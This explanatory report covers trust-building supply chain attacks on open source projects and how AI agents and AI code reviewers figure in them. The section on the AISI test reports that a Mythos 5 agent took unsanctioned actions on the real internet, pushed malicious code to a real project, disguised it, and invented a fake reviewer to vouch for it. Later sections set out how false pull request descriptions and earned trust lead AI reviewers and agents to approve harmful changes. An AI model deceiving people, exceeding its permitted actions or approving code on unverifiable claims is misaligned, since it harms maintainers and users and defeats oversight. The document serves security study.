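In 2018, an attacker took over event-stream, a JavaScript package that at least 3,931 other packages used. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and had hardly worked on this one for two years. The takeover is hard to reconcile with Cox's description of the later XZ attack as apparently the first serious known supply chain attack (an attack through a component that other software includes) on widely used open source software.

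Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports that on 5 August 2018, someone calling themselves Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package named flatmap-stream. A user called right9ctrl then offered to help Tarr with event-stream, and Tarr gave them full publishing rights. Some minor updates and new examples followed in early September. On 9 September, right9ctrl released a version of event-stream that automatically brought in flatmap-stream, and on 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream containing malicious code came out.

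The code targeted users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code collected account details and private keys from wallets holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay's team first believed that no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that several had.

Accounts differ on how much trust the attacker earned first. According to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*, right9ctrl made a series of meaningful contributions before Tarr handed over the package. Snyk puts the handover before the September commits. Tarr's explanation fits Snyk's order better. He said that a stranger emailed him wanting to maintain the package, and that he gave it to him, having not used it for years and getting nothing from it. If that is what happened, the attacker needed to do little more than offer to help.

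Users trusted event-stream because of the reputation Tarr had built for it since 2011, and few of them would have known or cared that someone else now published it. The attacker acquired that reputation along with the publishing rights, so event-stream is a borderline case between a reputation-building attack and the simple transfer of a trusted project.

The event-stream attack took far less time to prepare than the XZ attack. About two months passed between the first harmless package and the malicious one, compared with almost 28 months between Jia Tan's first patch and XZ version 5.6.0. The event-stream attack also lasted longer. On 29 October, a developer named Jayden Seric reported an unexpected warning about outdated code in nodemon, a popular programming tool that depended on event-stream. Another developer suspected an attack on 20 November, and npm removed the package on 26 November,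 52 days after the malicious version appeared. Snyk doubts that anyone would have noticed the attack for a long time without the warning.

How much the attackers had to do to get access seems to have depended much more on the maintainer's circumstances than on the damage the access could do. Collin still cared about XZ and handed over authority gradually. Tarr had moved on from event-stream, so keeping it brought him only work. A rule requiring a long record before anyone could publish event-stream would have slowed the attack, but it might also have left thousands of projects depending on an unmaintained package.

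### Bad patches from strangers

A test on the Linux kernel gives some idea of how reviewers treat a contributor with no reputation. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would accept small bug fixes that also introduced a new flaw. They emailed these "hypocrite commits", as they called them, under two invented names, which broke the kernel's rules for contributors.

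The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated the following spring. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021) traced five patches to the false names. One was a genuine fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. The other four belonged to the experiment. A maintainer accepted one of these, which was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. The remaining three contained real flaws, and maintainers accepted none of them. Reviewers answered two of the three within hours and the third after six days. One reviewer took the sender for a beginner and patiently explained how to correct the patch.

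In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) wrote that they waited for a maintainer to respond that a patch looked good, then pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct fix. The board reported instead that reviewers found the problems themselves. The board's account is more reliable because the Minnesota team later confirmed the board's findings, apart from one missing email address, in a message quoted by Cook (2021), a member of the board.

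Mason and colleagues concluded that the review process had worked as intended. Three patches are too few to support much confidence in that, because reviewers who missed a third of all bad patches would still catch three in a row about 30% of the time. LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021) adds that the maintainers rejected the patches, but not always because of the planted flaw. The invented senders had no track record, so the test can't show how the reviewers would have treated a longtime colleague.

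The board's second investigation is more informative about trusted contributors. Minnesota researchers had sent the kernel roughly 400 bug fixes since 2018 under their own names, and the affair put all of them in doubt. More than 80 developers helped to re-review 435 commits, finding 349 correct and 39 in need of removal or repair. Other developers had already fixed another 25, and most of the rest were obsolete or unrelated. About one commit in seven had therefore needed correction after passing review, even though the researchers had almost certainly sent nearly all the commits in good faith. Honest mistakes differ from backdoors, and many of these concerned obscure problems, but the number that passed review suggests that a deliberate flaw from a respected contributor could have passed too.

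### The argument over consent

The experiment caused an ethical dispute before a technical one. After Lu announced the paper on Twitter in November 2020, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists wrote to the conference that had accepted it. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the researchers had experimented on people without any sign of approval from an ethics board. They feared that bad patches might spread, because automated systems copy kernel changes into other versions and may not copy the later correction. They also warned that maintainers would stop trusting academics.

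Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals, and that no flawed patch had gone beyond email. They had asked their university's ethics board only afterwards, and it ruled that the work was not human research. They apologised for wasting maintainers' time.

The issue came up again in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher sent the kernel poor patches based on the output of an experimental tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, mistook them for a continuation of the earlier experiment and asked the community to stop accepting anything from the university. Pavel Machek (2021), another kernel developer, pointed out that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the kernel community owed the university an apology too.

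In Lu (2021), *An open letter to the Linux community*, the researchers apologised again and explained that they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the test would have been on the lookout for the patches. This is the best argument in their favour, but community leaders could have agreed to the test while individual reviewers remained unaware. When Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper two days later, they accepted that they should have obtained the leaders' approval of the aims and methods first.

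Readers argued the same point under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff, and another replied that someone senior authorises those tests. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the original complaint, argued that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm. His objection seems sound, particularly for volunteers, and anyone who wants to test real gatekeepers with deceptive contributions will have to answer it.

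### Similar approaches to other projects

Two and a half weeks after Freund's public warning, two open source foundations reported that someone might be trying the XZ approach elsewhere. They were the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails that the OpenJS council received under different names. The senders urged the council to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but didn't name any, and wanted to become maintainers despite having done little for the project. OpenJS gave none of them access. It recognised a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted the US government's cybersecurity agency.

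Nobody had submitted harmful code, so the motive remains an inference. If these were attacks, the senders copied the pressure on Collin but skipped the months of useful work. They would have had to rely on false urgency instead of a track record, and a council of several people was a harder target than one exhausted volunteer.

Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs, including unknown people who ask to become maintainers, endorsements from other unknown people, and urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a check. They also advise maintainers to notice when an exchange makes them feel inadequate, which describes Collin's situation in June 2022 fairly well. These signs would have been useful to Tarr, but they fit Jia Tan less well. By the middle of 2022, Collin was already familiar with Jia Tan, and only the people applying the pressure were unknown to him. Honest but impatient users of a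 neglected project can also show several of these signs at once.

The foundations recommend that projects have a second developer review changes, even those from a maintainer, limit who can publish, and periodically check whether anyone has met their maintainers. Ginn and Arasaratnam concede that these measures will not stop a persistent attacker and that this kind of manipulation is hard for software to detect.

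### The attacks nobody has found

The four episodes differ most in how much trust the outsiders had before they tried to use it.

| Case | Time spent | Trust gained | What was exploited | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | About 28 months before the first harmful release | Earned through real work, with pressure from probable Sybil identities | An overstretched maintainer's need for help, then the right to publish | A developer investigated unusual processor use during logins |
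| event-stream, 2018 | About two months before the malicious code | An offer of help and at most a short record | An owner who had moved on, and the package's existing reputation | A developer reported an unexpected warning in another tool |
| Hypocrite commits, 2020 | Less than two weeks | None under the false names | Reviewers' willingness to consider strangers' fixes | Reviewers rejected the flawed patches, and the researchers later announced the study |
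| Approaches to OpenJS, reported in 2024 | Unknown, with little earlier involvement | None | Maintainers' sense of duty | The council noticed similar emails under different names |

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often such attacks happen or succeed, because only the attacks that someone discovered are known. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) observe that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. This overstates how well the event-stream attack was stopped, since the malicious code reached Copay's users before anyone caught it.

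The two successful attackers were also caught in much the same way. Their harmful code had a visible side effect, and someone working on a different program was curious enough to investigate. If Jia Tan's backdoor had used less processor time, Freund might have had no reason to look. The known cases therefore probably over-represent attackers whose code had noticeable side effects.

This makes it risky to treat XZ as typical. Most such attacks may need far less than twenty-eight months, as event-stream suggests, or other attackers may have waited longer and still be waiting. Hardly anyone may attempt this at all, because stolen passwords offer a quicker way in than two years of unpaid work. After XZ, developers built tools to search Linux packages for similar backdoors, and these could find past attacks that resemble it. They can't find an attacker who is still building trust, because that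 person's contributions so far are all sound.

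## What happens when the gate is automatic or the contributor is an AI agent?

Jia Tan worked on XZ for about fourteen months before Lasse Collin let them merge changes directly. An automatic gate can take much less work to pass, because its rule may count contributions regardless of their significance. In research disclosed in January 2024, two security researchers got past a gate at PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by correcting one typo.

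### One typo at PyTorch

In 2021, GitHub introduced a rule that automated jobs from first-time contributors need approval. John Stawinski and Adnan Khan got past this gate at PyTorch by submitting a typo fix, which the project accepted. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains that this made them contributors, so jobs on their later pull requests ran without approval. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have used this access to put malicious code into PyTorch itself.

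OODA Loop reports that the researchers told Meta about the problem, for which Meta paid them $5,000, and that they found thousands of other projects vulnerable to the same approach. Khan had already tried it on one of GitHub's own projects and received $20,000.

This was a small-scale value imbalance attack. The beta score gives a contributor with one good act only 2/3, but GitHub's rule distinguished only between new and not new, so one merged typo fix counted for as much as a hundred merged features. The rule also let someone who had earned trust by correcting spelling run code on the project's machines.

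The rule had a different purpose, which GitHub (2021) presented as helping maintainers combat "bad actors" who were abusing its automated service. People who spread such abuse across many projects are unlikely to get a correction merged in each one first, but someone targeting a single valuable project will willingly do so.

The suggested remedy was to require approval for all outside collaborators, not only first-time contributors. A maintainer then decides each time, so an attacker can't use a typo fix to skip later approvals. But a maintainer who has to approve dozens of harmless runs a week from familiar people may soon approve them without looking, which helps an attacker who has become familiar. Willison thought GitHub could also make it more obvious when approving a run gives the contributor lasting privileges.

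GitHub leaves the approval setting to each project, organisation or enterprise, so the remedy is still optional. The strict option is now called "Require approval for all external contributors", according to Guideflow's *How to require approval for fork pull request workflows*. The documentation for ghsec, a third-party tool that checks GitHub security settings, lists approval for first-time contributors as the expected default in recently created projects and classes it as secure. A project that relied on that check could have the same weakness as PyTorch.

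In June 2026, GitHub released a preview of rules that let administrators list who may start automated jobs and which events may trigger them (GitHub, 2026). By default, anyone with write access to a project can start its jobs. Under the new rules, a project can let someone contribute code directly without letting them run that code on the project's machines. Administrators can first try a rule in a trial mode to see what it would block. The rules limit the access a contributor can gain through a good record, which helps even when the project has misjudged the person, but only if an administrator sets them up.

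### Tools and extensions that turned malicious

Software registries and browser stores have a similar weakness. A user decides once whether to install a product, and later versions arrive under the same name, often automatically. Two cases from 2025 were broadly similar, but the product in one was clean for about two days, while the products in the other were clean for years.

The package postmark-mcp, published on the npm registry, let AI assistants send email through a service called Postmark. It was an MCP server, a program that connects an AI assistant to an outside tool through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, wrote that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" before adding a backdoor. That one-line change secretly copied every email to the developer's server.

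The fifteen versions of postmark-mcp that preceded the malicious one spanned only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the package's first appearance to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, warned that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it becomes malicious, which may be true of other tools but was not true of this one.

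Most of the trust must therefore have come from impersonation and the publisher's other work, rather than from the package's clean versions. The package copied the name and code of Postmark's official library. Its publisher had 31 other packages on npm and, according to Koi, used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Koi asked the developer for an explanation but got no answer, and could not tell whether the developer had planned the attack from the start or decided on it later.

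It is unclear how many people the package reached. Koi estimated 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, and concluded that about 300 organisations were affected, sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The two download figures are compatible, because the package was on npm for only about ten days, but neither is a count of users, and the figure of 300 organisations is a guess. Koi's automated monitoring flagged the package because its behaviour had changed. The developer then deleted it from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

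Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) describes a group, named ShadyPanda by Koi, that uploaded ordinary-looking Chrome and Edge extensions over seven years. Five of them worked as advertised until mid-2024, when an update let the group control what code they ran. Three of the five dated from 2018 or 2019, according to SecurityWeek, so they had been clean for roughly five to six years. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that the extensions then recorded users' browsing.

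SecurityWeek reports that all five extensions gained Google's "Featured" and "Verified" badges. Koi researcher Tuval Admoni, quoted in Information Age, makes this claim only for "some" of the group's extensions. He says the badges brought "instant trust and massive distribution". The owner could still replace an extension's code after it received a badge.

The long wait accounts for only about 300,000 of the 4.3 million users in the headline figure, those who had one of the five extensions that turned malicious in 2024. (SecurityWeek reports more users than that for Clean Master alone, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's total for all five.) The other 4 million had one of five different Edge extensions from the same publisher, which were part of a parallel spying campaign. One of these, WeTab, had 3 million users. Microsoft has since removed the extensions identified as malicious from its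 store, according to a statement in Tom's Guide's *Over 4 million users hit with spyware*.

In early 2024, while the five extensions were still clean, the same group published another that hijacked people's web searches. The hijacking evidently did not stop the other extensions from reaching their users. A gatekeeper that keeps a separate record for each product can miss the connection between products controlled by the same party.

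The two cases also show that whether an attack succeeds can depend heavily on what a gatekeeper counts. A requirement of ten clean releases would have let postmark-mcp through within two days, while a requirement of six months on the registry would have kept it out. ShadyPanda's older extensions would have met both requirements.

### The agent that collected merged pull requests

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, mentioned at least six merged pull requests at the open source project OpenClaw, and said it wanted to contribute to other projects. Lawson works for Socket, a company that sells software security tools.

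In *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, Socket's Sarah Gooding examined the account behind the email. Within two weeks of its creation, the account had opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects. Maintainers had merged several, including some at Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, two well-known tools for JavaScript developers. The agent disclosed that it was an AI in its email to Lawson but not on GitHub, where maintainers decided whether to accept its work.

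Nobody has shown that the agent did anything malicious. "Reputation farming" is Socket's interpretation of its behaviour. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports Socket's argument that agents able to submit so many pull requests could prepare for future attacks on important projects. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the warning, though that doesn't make it wrong. Self-promotion is at least as plausible an explanation. The email listed merged pull requests as a job applicant would list past employers, and many honest programmers collect merged pull requests to promote themselves.

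The agent also averaged barely more than one pull request per project, which would not persuade a maintainer like Collin to share control. But a rule like PyTorch's requires only one, so each merged correction could lift the account out of first-time status in another project. A record spread thinly across many projects is therefore well suited to automatic gates with low requirements. There is no sign that whoever ran the agent planned this.

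Some projects refuse work from AI agents, which gives agents an ordinary reason not to disclose what they are. A missing disclosure is therefore weak evidence of a planned attack, but it deprives maintainers of information that many of them want. Agents can also put personal pressure on a maintainer in public. Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, was one of the projects that refused agents' work. When its maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned down an agent's contribution that month, the agent allegedly published a blog post accusing him of "ego and insecurity", Axios reports. It apologised the next day.

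### The agent that invented a supporter

An agent deliberately created this kind of pressure in July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation. AISI was measuring how well AI models could break into simulated networks. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

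Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs, so these figures imply that it went out of bounds in nine of them, or about one in five. That is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent created a GitHub account and opened a pull request to add malicious code to myNetwork, a real open source network scanner. The agent had wrongly concluded that the project was connected to its task. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the mistake to the developer's email domain, which the agent had also seen in the test environment.

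Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas with no role in the project, noticed it and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) reports that he had been rejected from more than 20 internships and was looking for open source work to improve his CV. The agent denied that anything was wrong and altered its pull request to look harmless. It also created a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany named Lena Brandt, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification", according to material from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces.

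This nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked his conclusion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and repeated the warning. The project's maintainer then refused the change for security reasons. AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but by Reuters' account Demir, a passing student, caught it and the maintainer acted on his warning. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

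The whole sequence took about 34.5 hours. "Lena Brandt" served the same purpose as the people who pressed Collin to share control of XZ, but they could point to Jia Tan's record of real work, which this agent lacked. The agent manufactured an endorsement without first earning trust, so a gatekeeper who ignored praise from unknown accounts would have seen only a stranger's pull request. After the warning, the agent considered continuing under a new identity, which would have been whitewashing.

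AISI attaches several caveats to the incident. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination unavailable to the public. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. In some runs, AISI used the wrong instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with the right instructions also exceeded those limits. The events were few, and AISI cannot say how likely they would be in other conditions.

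It is also unclear whether the agent knew that it was deceiving real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent's recorded reasoning described GitHub as probably "genuinely real", but that it seems to have decided the developers were part of the test. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but it explains the hacking better than the deception. Nobody had asked the agent to invent a reviewer, and Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

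Whether the agent believed it was in a simulation matters a great deal to anyone trying to make such models safer, but much less to a maintainer, who has to judge the same code and the same false endorsement either way.

### What AI makes cheaper

The best-supported change is that useful contributions take less work to produce. Kai Gritun's merged pull requests are a small example. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the largest, a project by the security firm and OpenAI to find and fix flaws in important open source software. In its first week, it produced 64 pull requests and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. Dozens of engineers took part, so it shows what experts can do with AI, not what one attacker could do with few resources. Axios mentions that an agent from the security company Aisle found three security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.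 A newcomer with findings like these would probably earn more goodwill than one with fifty spelling corrections.

An attacker building trust needs the same kind of work that these contributors did, though none of them was attacking anyone. AI makes little difference at a gate like PyTorch's, where fixing one typo was already enough. It can save more effort on a target like XZ, where Jia Tan spent more than two years on a single project. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one project. If AI lets them work on ten projects with the effort that one used to take, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

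That calculation assumes the attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. The OpenJS council spotted the suspicious emails it received by their similarity, and anyone looking at Kai Gritun's account could see all 103 pull requests at once. An attacker who works on many projects leaves more evidence to compare, and discovering one attempt can expose the others.

When AI makes contributing easier, a record of fifty useful fixes also screens out fewer impatient attackers. In an invented example, one newcomer in a hundred is an attacker, and a fifth of honest newcomers but only a tenth of attackers complete fifty fixes. About one in 200 people with that record is then an attacker. If AI lets every attacker complete the fixes while the completion rate for honest newcomers stays the same, the proportion rises to about one in 21. The real increase would be smaller because honest newcomers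 use AI too.

There is less evidence on false identities. In the AISI incident, one agent spent a day and a half running two GitHub accounts in the same argument and writing to maintainers under other invented names. Keeping many identities convincing for months is harder, because each needs its own history and a slip can connect it to the others. No published case shows an agent doing this. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher who studies attacks of this kind, told Reuters that autonomous agents "could dramatically increase the scale" of attempts to trick maintainers. This forecast is reasonable, since even the flimsy identities that pressed Collin may have helped.

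The evidence is weakest on whether AI agents can be patient enough for a long reputation-building attack. Kai Gritun's documented activity covers two weeks, and the AISI agent's main effort lasted less than two days. Neither held back a harmful act while its reputation grew. An agent doing this for two years would need a way to carry its plan and accounts from one run to the next. AISI saw a simple version of that when one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub and later agents picked them up, but only over a few days.

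A human operator could more easily provide the patience and leave the daily work to an agent. That would have saved Jia Tan a great deal of effort but ShadyPanda much less, because a working extension can gain users for years with little attention from its owner.

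## Do AI reviewers believe claims about who approved or wrote a change?

The agent in the AI Security Institute incident invented an engineer to endorse its code, and a student had to decide whether to believe the endorsement. In a project with an AI reviewer, a language model may have to make that decision. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight AI reviewers respond to harmful changes with false descriptions. It found that a reviewer can reject a change under one framing and approve the same code under another.

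### The same flaw under fifteen descriptions

Melo and colleagues started from 150 published security fixes in open source projects. For each one, they took the code as it stood just after the fix, reversed the fix to bring back the old flaw, and submitted the reversal as a pull request. The flaws therefore came from real projects rather than being invented by a model.

Each flaw appeared under 15 descriptions, which made 2,250 pull requests. Two language models wrote the descriptions, which fall into four groups:

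| What the description relies on | What it claims or does | Can the reviewer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine engineering | The change is a clean-up or build maintenance, or tests show that it is safe | Mostly, by looking at the change |
| The rest of the project | The change fixes a bug, improves security or removes a redundant check | Only by reading more of the code |
| Outside evidence | Someone approved the change earlier, an expert assessed it, or published guidance or other software requires it | Usually not |
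| Pressure or distraction | It is urgent, full of jargon, padded with unrelated edits, or credits an AI agent with the code | It varies |

Keeping the code fixed separates two explanations for a wrong approval. A reviewer that approves the removal of a password check may have missed the danger, or it may have noticed the removal and accepted the excuse for it. If it rejects the same code under another description, it was able to find fault with the code, and the description is the most likely reason for the different decision. The difference could also be random, because language models can answer the same question differently each time and each reviewer saw each pull request only once. Averages over many changes are therefore more reliable than any single pair of decisions.

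The reviewers worked on an isolated server, where they could read the changed files and search the rest of the code. Melo and colleagues condensed the project's history to hide the original fix. They told the reviewers to review the change and give a decision, but didn't mention security.

The researchers measured the rejection rate, which is the share of harmful pull requests that a reviewer turned down, and the security-reason rate, which counts only rejections that identified the security problem. Another language model read the reviewers' explanations to decide which rejections qualified, and the researchers spot-checked its decisions. The distinction is useful because a reviewer might reject a backdoor only for untidy formatting, which the attacker could fix before trying again.

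To focus on difficult cases, Melo and colleagues first had two cheap reviewers, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, review all 2,250 pull requests. They kept the 1,062 that at least one reviewer approved. Both models were also used in the main test, so their low scores there are partly a result of this selection.

The selection also affects comparisons between descriptions. Flaws described as clean-ups, a weak description, stayed in the set only if they were hard to spot, while easier flaws also stayed in when their descriptions were more persuasive. The true difference between weak and persuasive descriptions is therefore probably larger than the published one.

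### Claims the reviewer cannot check

The reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) did best on every type of flaw. They rejected about 70% or more of the pull requests under every description. The other five, based on Grok Code Fast, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, did about 20 percentage points worse on average.

Weaker reviewers rejected under 35% of the changes when the description claimed that the change had already been approved or was needed for compatibility with other software. They rejected about half when the description presented the change as a clean-up or a security improvement. A clean-up should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so a reviewer can disprove that description by noticing that the behaviour changes, but they can't disprove a claim of earlier approval by reading the code.

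GPT-5.4-nano often rejected pull requests whose descriptions mentioned new tests, because the tests weren't there. When a description cited an invented earlier review, there was no such discrepancy to find. The description also seems to have affected how thoroughly the model checked. It looked at the list of changed files about three times as often when the description listed many minor edits as when it contained a supposed expert assessment.

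GLM-5 did well overall, but it also did worst when the description claimed earlier approval. Of the changes it approved under this claim, it rejected more than 80% under other descriptions. That figure is limited evidence of the claim's effect, because GLM-5 rejected most changes under every description and would usually have rejected the same changes on other occasions even if its mistakes had been random. Stronger evidence comes from its worse performance under this claim and from its own explanations. In one case it rejected a change for removing critical security features under false pretences, then approved the same code as a correct clean-up when the description claimed prior approval.

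Crediting the code to an AI agent had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but Grok Code Fast and GPT-5.4-nano tended to treat AI authorship as a sign that the change was harmless. The weaker reviewers differed even more in how they responded to emotional appeals. Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of these changes, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned for longer and rejected 80%.

The two best reviewers resisted false descriptions in different ways. GPT-5.5 investigated more extensively than the others and rejected many changes that didn't match their descriptions, but it mentioned malicious intent in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in about a quarter of its reviews. An explicit warning of deception is more useful to a project because it gives maintainers a reason to examine the account's other work. If a change is rejected for an ordinary bug, the author can correct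 it and resubmit.

Whether reviewers rejected a change for the right reason depended heavily on the type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both identified the security problem in over 80% of cases involving SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. For use-after-free flaws, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, they identified it in only 30% and 20% of cases, respectively. Strict scoring explains some of the gap, since reviewers often described the memory error accurately but got no credit because they didn't say how an attacker could exploit it.

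The main weakness of SEVRA-BENCH is that it contains no harmless pull requests, so a reviewer that rejected everything would score 100%. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell how much of the best reviewers' lead came from better judgment rather than strictness. The models may also have seen these public flaws and fixes during training, so they could do worse on new ones.

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and GLM-5.3 has followed GLM-5. The exact percentages are therefore out of date, but if a reviewer has no way to check a claim, a more capable model won't be able to check it either.

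### What a name or track record adds

SEVRA-BENCH leaves out the author's reputation. The closest test of it on code is *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), in which models judged 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect solutions to programming problems. A comment at the top presented the author as an expert or a beginner, while the program stayed the same.

The expert label lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect programs by only about 1 to 4 percentage points across C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, so GPT-4o accepted slightly more of them. The beginner label lowered its accuracy on correct programs by about 4 to 6 points. A comment declaring the code correct lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on incorrect programs by 15 to 19 points, while the expert label hardly affected that model's judgement of them. These are old models, and the incorrect programs were wrong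 answers to exercises, not code with hidden backdoors. But an attacker facing such a reviewer would have gained more from asserting that the code was correct than from claiming expertise.

A stated track record had a clearer effect in academic peer review. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing one fact about the author at a time. In one comparison, the author had either 100 publications in leading venues or none. Depending on the model, the well-published author received the higher rating for roughly 20% to 50% of the papers, and the reverse was rare. A hundred publications are fairly comparable to a hundred merged pull requests, though these models were rating quality rather than looking for sabotage.

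Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report a hidden preference for prestigious universities. Ministral 8B's whole-number ratings favoured the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 1.5%. The researchers then calculated a finer rating from the probability the model gave each possible score, and the figures rose to 68.6% and 26.6%. They suggest training had masked a much stronger bias. However, both measures favoured the stronger university two and a half to three times as often as the weaker one, so the finer rating may mostly be breaking ties over tiny differences, which would affect only borderline decisions.

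Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that information about authors had modest effects on an AI reviewer's decisions. They collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from a leading journal, shown with invented authors or none. Showing an author's name and university lowered recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Authors from less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field, but prestige had only a small effect on rejection, and this mostly disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

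An AI reviewer's explanation may not reveal that a claim about who wrote something influenced its decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models choosing between two answers preferred those labelled as coming from an expert, then an ordinary person, then an AI, then an unknown source, but they rarely mentioned the label in their reasons. In an earlier version, *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the "human" and "AI" labels on one set of answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 16 percentage points, and how often Gemini did by 22.

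The evidence on prestige is mixed. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models with 220,564 prompts. Adding a citation, real or invented, led the models to make more false statements, but the publication's prestige and the author's demographics hardly mattered. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), by contrast, reports that models gave more weight to endorsers with greater expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions. If the presence of support sometimes matters more than its quality, an attacker may not need an impressive endorser.

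### Trust built over several encounters

A label can supply a reputation at once, but an attacker usually has to build one over time. The closest published test of that process is *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents that look for help on websites. It used 56 simulated workplace tasks in which a site gave correct, checkable help and then asked for a harmful action that the user hadn't authorised.

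The agents complied more often when the site had helped them more. With OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, the harmful request succeeded in 25.0% of the tasks when the site hadn't helped and 85.7% after five helpful steps. With ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. Xu and colleagues counted a task as a success for the attacker if either of two attempts worked, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. Two other kinds of harmful request also succeeded more often after the site had helped.

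Trust may not fully explain the result, because by the fifth step the agent had built much of its work around the site's instructions, and the harmful request may have looked like the next step. A comparison with equally long but unhelpful material would have helped separate the two explanations. Everything also happened within one task, whereas an attacker might spend months or years on a software project.

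An older model, GLM-5.1, complied in 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 67.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older model checking more before acting. The two models may differ in more than age, but the result is a reason not to assume that each new model will be harder to deceive.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that exchanged answers and gave each other trust scores during a trial period. When the scores stayed fixed after the trial, an attacker that answered correctly during it and misled the group afterwards defeated this defence for every model tested. Updating the scores occasionally after the trial restored much of the protection. The paper calls this attack a worst case because a real attacker wouldn't know about the trial. In open source, though, the attacker often would know, since projects tend to publish their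 rules for new contributors.

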